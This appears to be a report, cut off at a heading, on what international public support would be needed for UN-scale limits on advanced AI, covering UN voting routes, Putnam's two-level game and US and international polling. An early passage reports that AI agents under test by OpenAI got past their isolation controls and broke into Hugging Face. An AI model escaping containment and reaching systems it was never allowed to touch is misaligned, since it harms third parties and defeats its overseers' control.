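# What deep public buy-in would require for swift, coordinated international action on advanced AI at United Nations scale

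## What public buy-in is and how it can reach an international decision

Public buy-in for international action on AI is the willingness of ordinary people, in many countries at once, to support joint limits on advanced AI and to keep supporting them when the drawbacks begin to show. Advanced AI, which many writers call "frontier AI", means the most capable general-purpose AI systems now in use or in development. Proposed limits range from inspections and licences to a ban on superintelligence, a type of AI not yet built that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Action at United Nations scale involves nearly all of the UN's 193 member states, whether or not a UN body runs it.

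Scholars of diplomacy have long disagreed about how much the public matters to international agreements. Some think governments act only when voters and campaigners push them. Others think officials and experts negotiate the important agreements, and public pressure mostly hinders them.

Speed matters because AI systems are changing faster than treaties are usually negotiated. METR, a group that tests AI systems, estimates that the AI company Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check that part. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR warn in *AI R&D-relevant model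 capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development are getting harder to measure. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes forecasts based on benchmarks, because data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling far shorter stretches of real research work than benchmarks suggest. A ten-year process would be hopelessly slow if Lifland and colleagues are right, but perhaps tolerable if Naam is. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a widely used AI platform. OpenAI detected suspicious activity six days after the intrusion ended and later called the episode a "warning shot", according to Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*.

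### What makes buy-in deep

Support for a policy is broad when a large share of people agree with it in a survey. As a working definition, deep public buy-in is broad support from people who consider the policy important, still favour it after hearing counter-arguments, and are willing to make sacrifices for it. This support must also be lasting and organised, and it must exist in the countries whose refusal would defeat an agreement. Each part of this definition needs its own measurement.

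| Part | Meaning | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | A large share of people agree | Random-sample surveys with several wordings of the same question |
| Salience | The issue matters to people compared with others, above all when they vote | Open questions about the country's most important problem; questions about which issue would change a vote |
| Stability | Agreement survives the other side's best case | Experiments in which a random half of respondents first read an argument against the policy |
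| Willingness to bear costs | People still agree when they know the price | Survey questions that name a price; donations, boycotts and votes |
| Persistence | Support lasts for years | Panels that put the same question to the same people again |
| Organisation | Supporters can act together | Paid memberships, local branches, unions and churches that adopt the demand |
| Spread | Support exists where a refusal would sink the agreement | Matching surveys across countries, set beside a list of the states that hold the chips and the companies |

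When polls are favourable, low salience is the easiest weakness in public support to miss. In April 2013, polls showed that about 90 per cent of Americans supported wider background checks on gun buyers, but the US Senate's 54 to 46 vote in favour fell six short of the 60 votes the measure needed. At election time, the issue mattered more to opponents than to most supporters, who were thinking about other things.

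People's willingness to make sacrifices is also hard to measure, because they often tell an interviewer they would give something up and then don't. A donation or a vote is therefore better evidence than a survey answer. Survey questions also have to specify what people would be accepting. For AI, that might be slower medical research, more expensive services, or the risk that a rival country cheats, and someone who accepts one of these may reject another.

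Which countries matter depends on compute, the specialised chips and processing power used to train and run AI systems. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, about 72 per cent of it has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. Public enthusiasm everywhere else would leave about four fifths of that hardware unaffected. The Netherlands and Taiwan are among the few other places that hold bottlenecks in chipmaking, and Taiwan has no seat at the UN.

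Nobody has established a threshold for any of these parts, or shown that an agreement needs all seven. Some parts can also exist without the others. A disciplined lobby is organised but lacks breadth, and public opinion on AI may well be broad but have little of the other parts.

### The routes to a decision

Governments can reach a decision at UN scale through the General Assembly, the Security Council, a treaty, or a forum that works by consensus, and these routes differ mostly in who can block a decision.

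Each of the 193 members of the General Assembly has one vote. Under Article 10 of the United Nations Charter, the Assembly may discuss anything within the Charter's scope and recommend action, but it generally cannot require states to act. *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* lists exceptions for internal UN matters, namely the budget, elections to other UN bodies, and membership. Most resolutions need a simple majority of those voting, which is 97 if all 193 vote. Recommendations on peace and security need two thirds, which is 129. A resolution on AI may therefore need either a simple majority or two thirds, depending on how its sponsors frame it. Abstentions lower both thresholds because only yes and no votes count under the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure*. If 43 states abstain, a simple majority of the remaining 150 is 76 votes, and two thirds is 100.

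Delegations usually prefer to avoid a vote. Roughly 80 per cent of Assembly resolutions pass by consensus, according to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*. Seeking consensus makes sense for a body that can only recommend, since a state that voted against a text has little reason to carry it out. Any state can end the consensus by requesting a vote, but it may lose that vote.

The Assembly can move quickly when its members want it to. A majority can call a special session, and an emergency special session goes straight to the full Assembly, skipping the committees. According to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*, the 1950 resolution "Uniting for peace" lets members take up a threat to the peace immediately when a veto has stopped the Security Council. Members have held 11 emergency special sessions so far, but the resolutions they adopt there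 are still recommendations.

Only the Security Council can bind every UN member at once. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, all members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, and no parliament has to ratify them first. A decision needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against it. A permanent member with doubts can abstain without blocking the decision, according to the UN's guide to Council voting. Before the Council orders measures such as cutting economic relations, it must determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

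This route has produced worldwide obligations quickly. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Security Council passed Resolution 1373, which ordered all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism. No mass campaign had asked for it, but all five permanent members wanted it. On AI, the two permanent members with most of the compute disagree about what role, if any, the UN should have.

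A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so a state that has not joined, called a non-party, has no obligations under it. Governments first agree on a mandate, often through an Assembly resolution, then negotiate and adopt a text. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, a conference adopts a text by two thirds of the states voting unless the same majority picks another rule. Signature usually comes next and signals an intention to join. Ratification is the domestic step by which a signatory accepts the treaty's obligations. Entry into force, when the treaty starts to bind its parties, usually follows a set number of ratifications. Drafters can set a low number so that the treaty takes effect early, even without the powerful states. Or they can require ratification by particular states, which lets any one of those states delay the treaty for everyone.

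Some forums work by consensus, which lets any one state block a decision by objecting. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has an explicit mandate to work this way, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on especially cruel or indiscriminate arms, follow the same practice. Human Rights Watch (2021) blamed this practice for letting a few countries stop progress on incendiary and autonomous weapons at that year's review conference. States can also block decisions about who takes part in a meeting. In November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of the CCW's annual meeting only if observers faced restrictions, so the delegates met informally (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia’s objections to civil society*, 2024).

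Deciding by consensus is partly a choice. *Majorities, Not Consensus*, from the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, points out that the convention's rules of procedure specify no voting method, and that UN lawyers advised in 1995 that the conference could choose a method other than consensus. States have not done so, presumably because the countries they would outvote are the ones whose weapons they want to limit. A majority vote would prevent a single state from blocking a decision, but it would not bring in states that stay away.

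### Bargaining abroad, approval at home

On all of these routes, governments cast the votes. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) gives the standard account of how people at home influence what their governments agree to. It describes a two-level game in which a leader negotiates a tentative text with other governments (Level I) and constituents at home ratify or reject it (Level II). Ratification here means any approval the deal needs in practice, whether from a parliament, a ministry, an army or the trade unions. A country's win-set is the set of all texts that would be ratified at home. Agreement is possible only where the win-sets of all the parties overlap, so anything that enlarges a win-set makes agreement more likely.

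Public support matters here because constituents compare a proposed agreement with having none. The less they would lose without one, the fewer agreements they will accept. If people become convinced that unlimited AI is dangerous, they will expect to lose more without an agreement, and their government's win-set should grow. Putnam expected self-sufficient countries like the United States to have smaller win-sets because most of their citizens lose little when talks fail. That makes an AI agreement harder to reach, since many of the AI chips are in the United States.

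A public that backs limits in general also leaves its negotiator more room than one that insists on a single text. In Putnam's example, 45 per cent of constituents like text A but would rather have no agreement than text B, 45 per cent like B but would rather have no agreement than A, and 10 per cent prefer B but would accept either. Each text then beats no agreement by 55 to 45, so the negotiator can win approval at home for whichever one the other side will sign. If instead 90 per cent like A and would rather have no agreement than B, only A can pass. A movement that unites a country behind a total ban may therefore make a partial agreement harder to reach.

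The United States shows how far national support can fall short of ratification. Two thirds of the senators present must consent to a treaty, which is 67 if all 100 attend. Each state has two senators, so 67 of them come from at least 34 states. Now suppose that 64 per cent of Americans support an AI treaty, but unevenly. In 33 states with 70 per cent of the population, support stands at 72 per cent. In the remaining 17 states, with 30 per cent of the population, it stands at 45 per cent. The national figure is

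0.70 × 72 + 0.30 × 45 = 63.9 per cent.

If every senator votes with the majority in their state, the treaty gets 66 votes and fails by one. Even fewer opponents could block it if they were concentrated in the least populous states. The 17 least populous held about 7 per cent of the population of the 50 states at the 2020 census, and their 34 senators are enough to block any treaty.

This arithmetic also overstates the public's influence, since senators answer to primary voters, donors and party leaders as well as to state majorities. But presidents conclude many international agreements without a two-thirds Senate vote, either on their own authority or with ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress.

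Doubts about ratification weaken negotiations long before a vote, because other governments will concede little to a president who may be unable to deliver. Putnam calls a promise that fails at home an involuntary defection, and thinks that fear of it can prevent a deal as surely as fear of cheating. This would justify including persistence and organisation in the definition, since a foreign government has more reason to believe in a coalition that has survived two elections than in a good month of polling.

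### How opinion reaches a government

Elections are the obvious channel for public demands, but they work mainly on issues that change votes. Parties that need the support of people who hold a demand can carry it further by putting it in a manifesto or coalition agreement, where it outlasts the news. Consumers can put pressure on companies directly, but they have less influence over AI developers that sell mainly to other businesses or armed forces. Courts allow a few determined plaintiffs to make a government apply existing law, which helps little where there is no law to apply. Elite opinion, meaning the views of scientists, executives, editors and former officials, also matters because these people can get a meeting with a minister when a voter can't.

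Campaigners whose own government will not listen sometimes seek help abroad, which Keck and Sikkink's *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998) calls the boomerang pattern. They pass their evidence to foreign allies, who press their own governments or an international organisation to put pressure on the campaigners' government. Keck and Sikkink found that these transnational advocacy networks did best with two kinds of issue: bodily harm to vulnerable people, where a short and clear chain of causes leads to someone responsible, and legal equality. Injuries to children who use chatbots would fit the first kind well, but a future loss of control over superintelligence fits it badly because there are no victims yet.

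Burstein reviewed the published studies in *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003) and found that public opinion affected policy in about three quarters of the cases where researchers had tested for an effect, and substantially in at least a third. The effect was stronger on issues that mattered more to the public, and it remained when studies accounted for parties and interest groups. In *Why Estimates of the Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy Are Too High* (2006), Burstein argued that such estimates are inflated because researchers study the issues that pollsters ask about, which are the ones the public already cares about.

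Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, reached a much bleaker conclusion. They compared 1,779 proposed changes in US policy with what people at different incomes wanted, and found that average citizens had almost no independent influence once the analysis accounted for the preferences of affluent citizens and organised interests. But Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, reanalysed the same data and found that the middle class and the rich had agreed on about nine proposals in ten. This overlap makes it hard to tell whose wishes the government followed, and ordinary people often got what they wanted either way.

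Most of this evidence concerns domestic policy. On foreign policy, Jacobs and Page (2005), in *Who Influences U.S. Foreign Policy?*, found that internationally minded business leaders had the most influence, followed by experts, with the general public having considerably less. The public appeared more influential in a later experiment. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2020), in *Public Opinion and Decisions about Military Force in Democracies*, presented hypothetical crises to members of Israel's parliament, who were more willing to use force when they learned that the public favoured it. However, war is about as salient as any issue, and AI treaties are far less salient. The most cautious interpretation is that broad support alone has a small effect on foreign policy, and that much of the public's remaining influence depends on salience and organisation.

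All of these studies come from countries with competitive elections. China has no competitive elections at the national level, and an agreement on advanced AI without China would leave out one of the two main developers. Putnam's scheme still applies to China because ratification need not be democratic. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty. The constituents who matter in China are presumably the party leadership, the ministries, the armed forces, the large technology companies and the scientists who advise them.

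Ordinary Chinese people have some influence, mostly over local matters. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, sent requests for help to more than 2,000 county governments and got more replies when the request hinted at collective action or at a complaint to higher officials. The central state, however, tries to prevent collective action. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, found that censors left much online criticism in place but removed posts that might lead to collective action. So even if the Chinese public met most of the definition of deep buy-in, the state would still suppress the organised part. Campaigners who hope to influence the Chinese government probably have to work through Chinese experts, or through foreign governments that make an agreement worthwhile for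 China.

### The rival view and how to test it

If expert channels are the only ones available in China, they may be enough elsewhere. On the rival view, bargains among governments and experts are enough without a mobilised public. Putnam's own leading case supports this view. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, Japan pledged faster growth and the United States promised to free its oil prices. The governments kept nearly all of these promises. In each country, a powerful minority inside the government already wanted the policy and used foreign pressure to overcome colleagues who did not. Unions and business groups helped in some places, but mass demonstrations weren't needed.

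Publicity can also do harm. Putnam argued that when an issue becomes political, it tends to draw in groups who are less worried about having no agreement, which shrinks the win-set. He thought this had happened on both sides of the Panama Canal negotiations. It is one reason diplomats like secrecy. Woodrow Wilson instead sought publicity in 1919, touring the United States to rally the public behind the Versailles Treaty, but the Senate rejected it. *The Ratification Premium*, a paper on arms control, similarly describes how even democratic leaders escape domestic constraints through deals with other elites, and argues that dovish presidents can do so too.

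The rival view, however, starts with a powerful minority that already wants the policy and does not explain where that minority comes from. Public pressure may have put that minority in place years earlier. Bonn also covered a couple of years of economic policy among a handful of allies. Limits on AI would have to hold for much longer, between rivals, through changes of government, and against opposition from companies with a great deal of money at stake.

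History can help to settle this if we ask the same four questions about each case. Did people answer a survey, or did they march, boycott and vote? How did the decision differ from what governments were already preparing? How long did it take to get from the first sustained public action to the first binding rule? Which countries stayed out?

The second question is the hardest because a frightening event can set off protests and negotiations at the same time, making the protests look like the cause of an agreement that was coming anyway. Useful evidence includes dates, records of what leaders said in private, and comparisons with similar issues that drew no protests. A case supports the rival view if officials had agreed on the essentials before the protests began, and counts against it if a proposal had stalled for years and moved only once politicians began to fear losing their seats. The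 fourth question guards against judging a treaty by how many states sign it, because a treaty that 150 states join in two years can still leave every builder of the technology free to carry on.

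## What surveys show about support for limits on advanced AI

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast and that the government should do more to control it, and they gave similar answers three years ago. In a July 2023 YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution, 72 per cent of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up (Axios, *Exclusive poll*, 2023). In September 2026, 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a report for AP-NORC, the polling centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago.

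Support in the United States for limits on advanced AI is broad and has lasted for several years. Pollsters have learned much less about what people would give up for these limits, how much the issue affects their votes, and whether people in other countries agree.

### What Americans want

*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The institute first gave respondents short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. Of those surveyed, 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent wanted it as quickly as possible. On a separate question, 64 per cent also wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe.

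The first 64 per cent combines people who would accept superhuman AI once it is proven safe with people who would never accept it. Both groups could support the same treaty today but might disagree later about when to lift it. The total is close to the 63 per cent of voters who wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence in September 2023, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*.

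The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll in which likely voters had to choose between pairs of policies. They preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 per cent to 8. Another option was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved such systems safe. Voters preferred mandatory standards to this ban by 66 to 21, but preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 to 17.

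Since 66 and 63 add up to 129, at least 29 per cent of voters must have preferred both standards to a ban and a ban to no regulation. These flexible voters enlarge what Putnam calls the win-set.

Support also crosses party lines. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers two surveys of a randomly recruited panel, found that 80 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans in summer 2026 thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The first survey also asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Donald Trump. The centre's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans disagreed least about AI regulation, though the gap was still 65 percentage points. A treaty that became one party's cause could therefore quickly lose the other party's voters.

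Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes similar caution among registered voters. The main US results are as follows.

| Survey | Sample and dates | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | When, if ever, to develop superhuman AI | 64% not until proven safe, or never; 5% as quickly as possible |
| Fox News | 1,001 registered voters, 12 to 15 December 2025 | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful; about 20% rapid |
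| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 adults, 17 February to 20 March 2026; 1,320 adults, 16 June to 19 July 2026 | Whether the government has done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI | Too little: 65%, then 68% |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, 10 to 11 June 2026 | Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% standards; 8% no regulation |
| AP-NORC (Labow) | 2,140 adults, 24 to 28 September 2026 | Whether AI is developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too quickly; 8% too slowly |

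### How wording and sponsors affect the answers

Academics at the University of Wisconsin–Madison began a survey a few days after the Future of Life Institute finished its own, and got milder answers. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) found that 26.5 per cent of 2,519 adults agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of its benefits, while 49.5 per cent disagreed. About 61 per cent supported research involving AI. However, their survey introduced AI by mentioning self-driving cars, photo apps and music recommendations, whereas the Future of Life Institute had described systems that surpass humans. Many people probably accept the AI they know but object to the kind that companies hope to build, so a campaign that seemed to oppose AI in general would risk losing their support.

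The form of a question also affects how much support a survey finds. The AI Policy Institute got its highest figures by asking people to agree or disagree with a statement: 86 per cent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82 per cent that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. People tend to agree with statements an interviewer puts to them, and an off switch sounds as if it has no downside. Across eight other questions about federal oversight, support ranged from 59 per cent for national-security testing to 78 per cent for standards over no regulation. The 78 per cent figure partly reflects how few people like the idea of no regulation.

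Some respondents have no firm opinion, and some survey questions don't reveal this. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of data on AI, includes a 50-state survey from 2025 that asked whether federal regulation would go too far or not far enough. Nationally, 41 per cent answered "not far enough", 27 per cent "too far", and about a third were unsure. In Annenberg's surveys, which asked about the government's record so far, only 1 per cent were unsure. The questions differ, but some of Annenberg's two-thirds majority might have said "not sure" if that option had been more obvious.

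The same 50-state survey is relevant to the Senate's two-thirds rule. In every state, more people feared too little regulation than too much, so opponents of stricter rules have no obvious regional stronghold. But people who feared too little regulation were not a majority in any state. Their highest share was 48 per cent, in Missouri and Washington.

The sponsors and samples of some surveys also call for some caution. The Future of Life Institute published its survey days before it launched the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter calling for a prohibition. The AI Policy Institute recruited respondents from opt-in panels, whose members choose to sign up for online surveys, and its results by age differ from those of two other surveys. Concern in its survey rose from 41 per cent among voters under 35 to 73 per cent among those aged 65 and over. Annenberg found the reverse in summer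 2026, with 47 per cent of adults under 30 expecting AI to harm the country, compared with 30 per cent of those 65 and over. AP-NORC also found more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 and over, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The questions differ, but opt-in panels are known to be least reliable for young adults, so the institute's sample may explain the contrast.

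Pollsters with no stake in the issue also find majority support for caution, but the high figures for a pause or a ban come mostly from campaigners' polls. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few Americans want to stop AI completely, although most want to slow it down. A temporary ban on more powerful systems falls between those two options, and voters could interpret it as either.

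### Costs and competition with China

Support for strict measures can weaken when people have a milder option. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57 per cent preferred banning data centres locally to allowing them with no AI rules. When the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to follow safety and security rules, support for the ban fell to 38 per cent. Those rules also included job protections such as retraining, so it's unclear whether safety or employment changed people's answers. Even so, AI companies could reduce support for a strict treaty by proposing weaker rules.

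Opponents' most persuasive argument is probably that limits would slow medical research. Annenberg asked about AI's effects in 13 areas, and medical research was the only one where optimists outnumbered pessimists, by 57 per cent to 16. In a multi-country survey by Ipsos and Google, which Stanford HAI summarises, 58 per cent thought it more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI, while 41 per cent preferred protecting affected industries through regulation. Google has an obvious interest in the subject, and the question was about protecting industries, which is different from preventing a disaster. Even so, regulation loses much of its appeal when people must weigh it against medical progress. Neither survey's question specified a delay, such as five years for a cancer drug, which would be a harder test of support for limits.

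Survey answers about China depend on whether people have to choose between careful development and staying ahead. When Fox News made voters choose, about four in five picked careful development. When CBS News asked 2,051 adults about both aims in September 2026, most wanted to slow AI down and also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. The United States can do both only if China slows down too, which is the best argument for a treaty that includes China.

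Americans seem to care more about keeping AI under human control than about outcompeting other countries. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, 43 per cent called US leadership in AI extremely or very important, including 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats. Another 22 per cent called it not too or not at all important.

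Pew found that 36 per cent of Americans think China is ahead in AI and only 12 per cent think the United States is, with a third unsure. People who believe their country is behind might see a freeze either as accepting second place or as a way to stop a stronger rival from pulling further ahead. They would hear both arguments if a treaty reached the Senate.

### Whom Americans would trust with advanced AI

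*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) came closer to the subject of international control. It surveyed 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 through a panel run by RAND, an American research organisation. On a ten-point scale, 78 per cent rated monitoring of the most capable AI systems at six or above. The figure was 72 per cent for both US leadership in AI and concern about China becoming the leader.

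Respondents then said whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, and none of the above. "None of the above" was the most common single answer. Among people who picked an actual arrangement, more than half chose one of the two partnerships, even though most of the sample wanted the United States to lead.

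Sargent and colleagues used a multinomial logit model to estimate how people's other answers changed their odds of choosing each option over "none of the above", holding factors such as age, sex and income constant. Each extra point on the scale for the importance of monitoring multiplied the odds of choosing a multinational partnership by about 1.23 (a coefficient of 0.208). Each extra point of concern about China multiplied the odds of choosing the US government by about 1.14 and private firms by about 1.11, but had no significant effect on the odds of choosing a multinational partnership.

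This is only somewhat encouraging for a treaty. Sargent and colleagues count people who answered "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some of them may distrust every institution on the list. A "multinational partnership" could mean a group of allies, or even of companies, that excludes China. And people who would let such a partnership run an AI system haven't agreed to let a UN body forbid one.

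The AI Policy Institute's results suggest that support is weakest for international coordination. Coordinating with allies on standards had 55 per cent support and 26 per cent opposition, and it had the lowest support in both parties among the 15 measures the institute compared by party. Export controls to keep AI from adversaries had the support of 72 per cent of Republicans and 61 per cent of Democrats. Americans would probably let a president negotiate limits, but they are not demanding it. An agreement that allowed inspections in China would have better prospects than one that seemed to give away an American lead.

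Distrust of politicians could help or harm a treaty limiting advanced AI. In AP-NORC's poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide the course of advanced AI, respondents ranked international scientific organisations first, with national government agencies very close behind. A treaty that gave scientists a visible role in verification might therefore be easier to defend at home than one that relied on officials.

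### Opinion in other countries

The international surveys that Stanford HAI compiles mainly cover everyday AI products, jobs and trust in regulators. They show the public mood in which governments would negotiate, but not whether people would support a limit on superintelligence.

People in much of Asia are more cheerful about AI than people in the West. In spring 2025 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries, and 59 per cent thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, although 52 per cent said the products made them nervous. Excitement was highest in China and Indonesia, while North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous.

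On average, 54 per cent trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. Trust was lowest in the United States, at 31 per cent, followed by Japan at 32, and highest in Singapore, at 81. It was 65 per cent in India and 55 in South Africa, and in Latin America it ranged from 48 per cent in Brazil to 67 in Chile and Mexico. Governments in high-trust countries may be able to join an agreement without much opposition at home, but their citizens have less reason to press them to join.

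Indians may be becoming more wary of AI. Between 2024 and 2025, the share who were nervous about it rose by 14 percentage points, the largest rise in any country surveyed, while the share who were excited rose by 2. India was also one of the few countries in the Ipsos and Google survey where more people chose regulation than innovation.

China, whose consent matters most after America's, is missing from the Ipsos figures on trust in government. An earlier KPMG study, which Axios cited in 2023, found that 86 per cent of respondents in China had confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 49 per cent in the United States. Some of that gap may reflect what people in China feel able to tell a pollster. The figures also don't show whether they would want their government to accept foreign inspectors.

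Africa has 54 of the 193 votes in the General Assembly, yet South Africa is the only African country in the Ipsos trust data. A 47-country study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG adds Nigeria and Egypt, but much of it is about AI in the workplace. Its Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians overall, a common problem with online surveys in countries where many people are offline.

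People in most countries would also be wary of an institution that the United States or China controlled. In 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. This favours a body with broad membership, although trust in the EU doesn't automatically transfer to the UN.

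### Whether AI changes votes

The US midterm elections of November 2026 showed that AI can affect how people vote, at least when the issue is data centres. People in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres and sided against the industry in all but one, according to a tally in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Other trackers had slightly different counts, and some results were still outstanding. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters opposed data centres in their community.

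In an NBC exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. The Free Press Journal describes the same 56 per cent as referring to "AI and data centers", so it's hard to tell how many voters were thinking about AI itself. Voters could call more than one issue crucial, and the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy all ranked higher. A pre-election Marquette poll of Wisconsin voters also ranked data centres below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

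Politicians can change position quickly when they fear losing their seats. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had promised to make his state the "epicenter of AI development" but announced a halt to new data-centre permits before the election. He lost to a Democrat who wanted a full moratorium.

Opposition to data centres does not necessarily mean support for a treaty, because it is largely about electricity bills, jobs and the local environment. If a town rejects a data centre, the company may simply build it in another state, and the town's vote does not limit what the company trains there. The wider public is also less worried about human extinction, the danger that a superintelligence treaty would address, than about hacking or job losses. In an October 2026 ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, 73 per cent of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems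 and 65 per cent a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, but only 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Hacking may therefore be a better starting point for an international agreement with public backing.

AI might matter more in the 2028 presidential election. Hart Research polled 3,011 likely Democratic primary voters in six early states between 26 October and 3 November 2026. The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo reported in *美 민주당 지지층, 차기 대선 후보에 "AI 기업 선거자금 거부해야* that 88 per cent wanted their party's candidate to promise a comprehensive AI law in the first year. A group that supports AI regulation hosted the event where party strategists saw the results. Primary voters can want such a promise and still choose a candidate for other reasons.

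### Opinion before and after the incidents of 2026

Frightening events could in principle strengthen broad support, but the evidence on the summer of 2026 is thin. The best source is Annenberg's panel, because 1,241 people answered in both the spring and the summer. The share who thought the government had done too little on AI rose from 65 to 68 per cent, and the share expecting AI to harm the country fell from 42 to 39 per cent, but both changes are within the margin of error. Opposition to local data centres, however, rose from 49 to 61 per cent.

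Annenberg's second round ended on 19 July, before the public knew that OpenAI's agents had been involved in the Hugging Face break-in. It shows that feelings about data centres had already hardened for other reasons, but it can't show how people reacted to that news.

Individual opinions in the panel were only moderately stable. Annenberg found that the correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for data centres. A correlation of 1 would mean that people's relative positions matched perfectly, and 0 would mean no relationship between the two answers. Some of the movement is ordinary survey noise, but many people evidently haven't settled on a view.

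The evidence over a longer period is mixed. In the AI Policy Institute's polls, the share of voters more concerned than excited about AI fell from 62 per cent in July 2023 to 56 per cent in June 2026. In Fox News polls, the share who were extremely or very worried rose 7 points in two years, to 63 per cent in December 2025. The AP-NORC and ABC polls were taken after the summer's incidents, but they can't show a shift because there was no earlier round of the same questions.

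### What people conclude after deliberating

Ordinary surveys measure people's views before they have thought much about a policy. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample, then survey the same people again after they have received balanced briefings, discussed the subject in small groups and questioned experts. A citizens' assembly is usually smaller and meets for longer, and its members write recommendations together.

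Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll on generative AI for Meta in 2023, with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Afterwards, a majority in each country thought AI's impact had been positive, and most participants would let chatbots use past conversations as long as users knew about it. But Meta builds these products, and participants discussed how chatbots should behave, so the poll didn't test whether people would still want a pause on advanced AI after hearing the case against one.

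In 2024, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave registered voters a briefing and arguments for and against each AI policy proposal before asking them to decide. Large majorities in both parties still favoured federal regulation of AI, which suggests that support for domestic rules can persist after people hear the arguments against them.

The People's Panel on AI, which met around the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, dealt more directly with international control. Its 11 members, selected to reflect the wider public, attended AI events over several days and recommended a global governing body that would include citizens as well as governments, scientists and companies. A panel of 11 people in one country is far too small to represent public opinion. To learn whether support for a treaty survives deliberation, organisers would need much larger random samples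 in several countries, including the United States and China, all discussing the same draft text.

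## Open letters, petitions and marches on advanced AI

Campaigners for limits on advanced AI have been far better at getting prominent people to sign letters than at getting the public to march. Tens of thousands of people have signed their letters, including Nobel laureates and a retired admiral, but only a few hundred joined what was then Britain's biggest AI protest, in February 2026. AI companies began to talk seriously about slowing down that summer, mostly in response to AI systems that had misbehaved and to worried employees.

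### From the pause letter to the employees' letter

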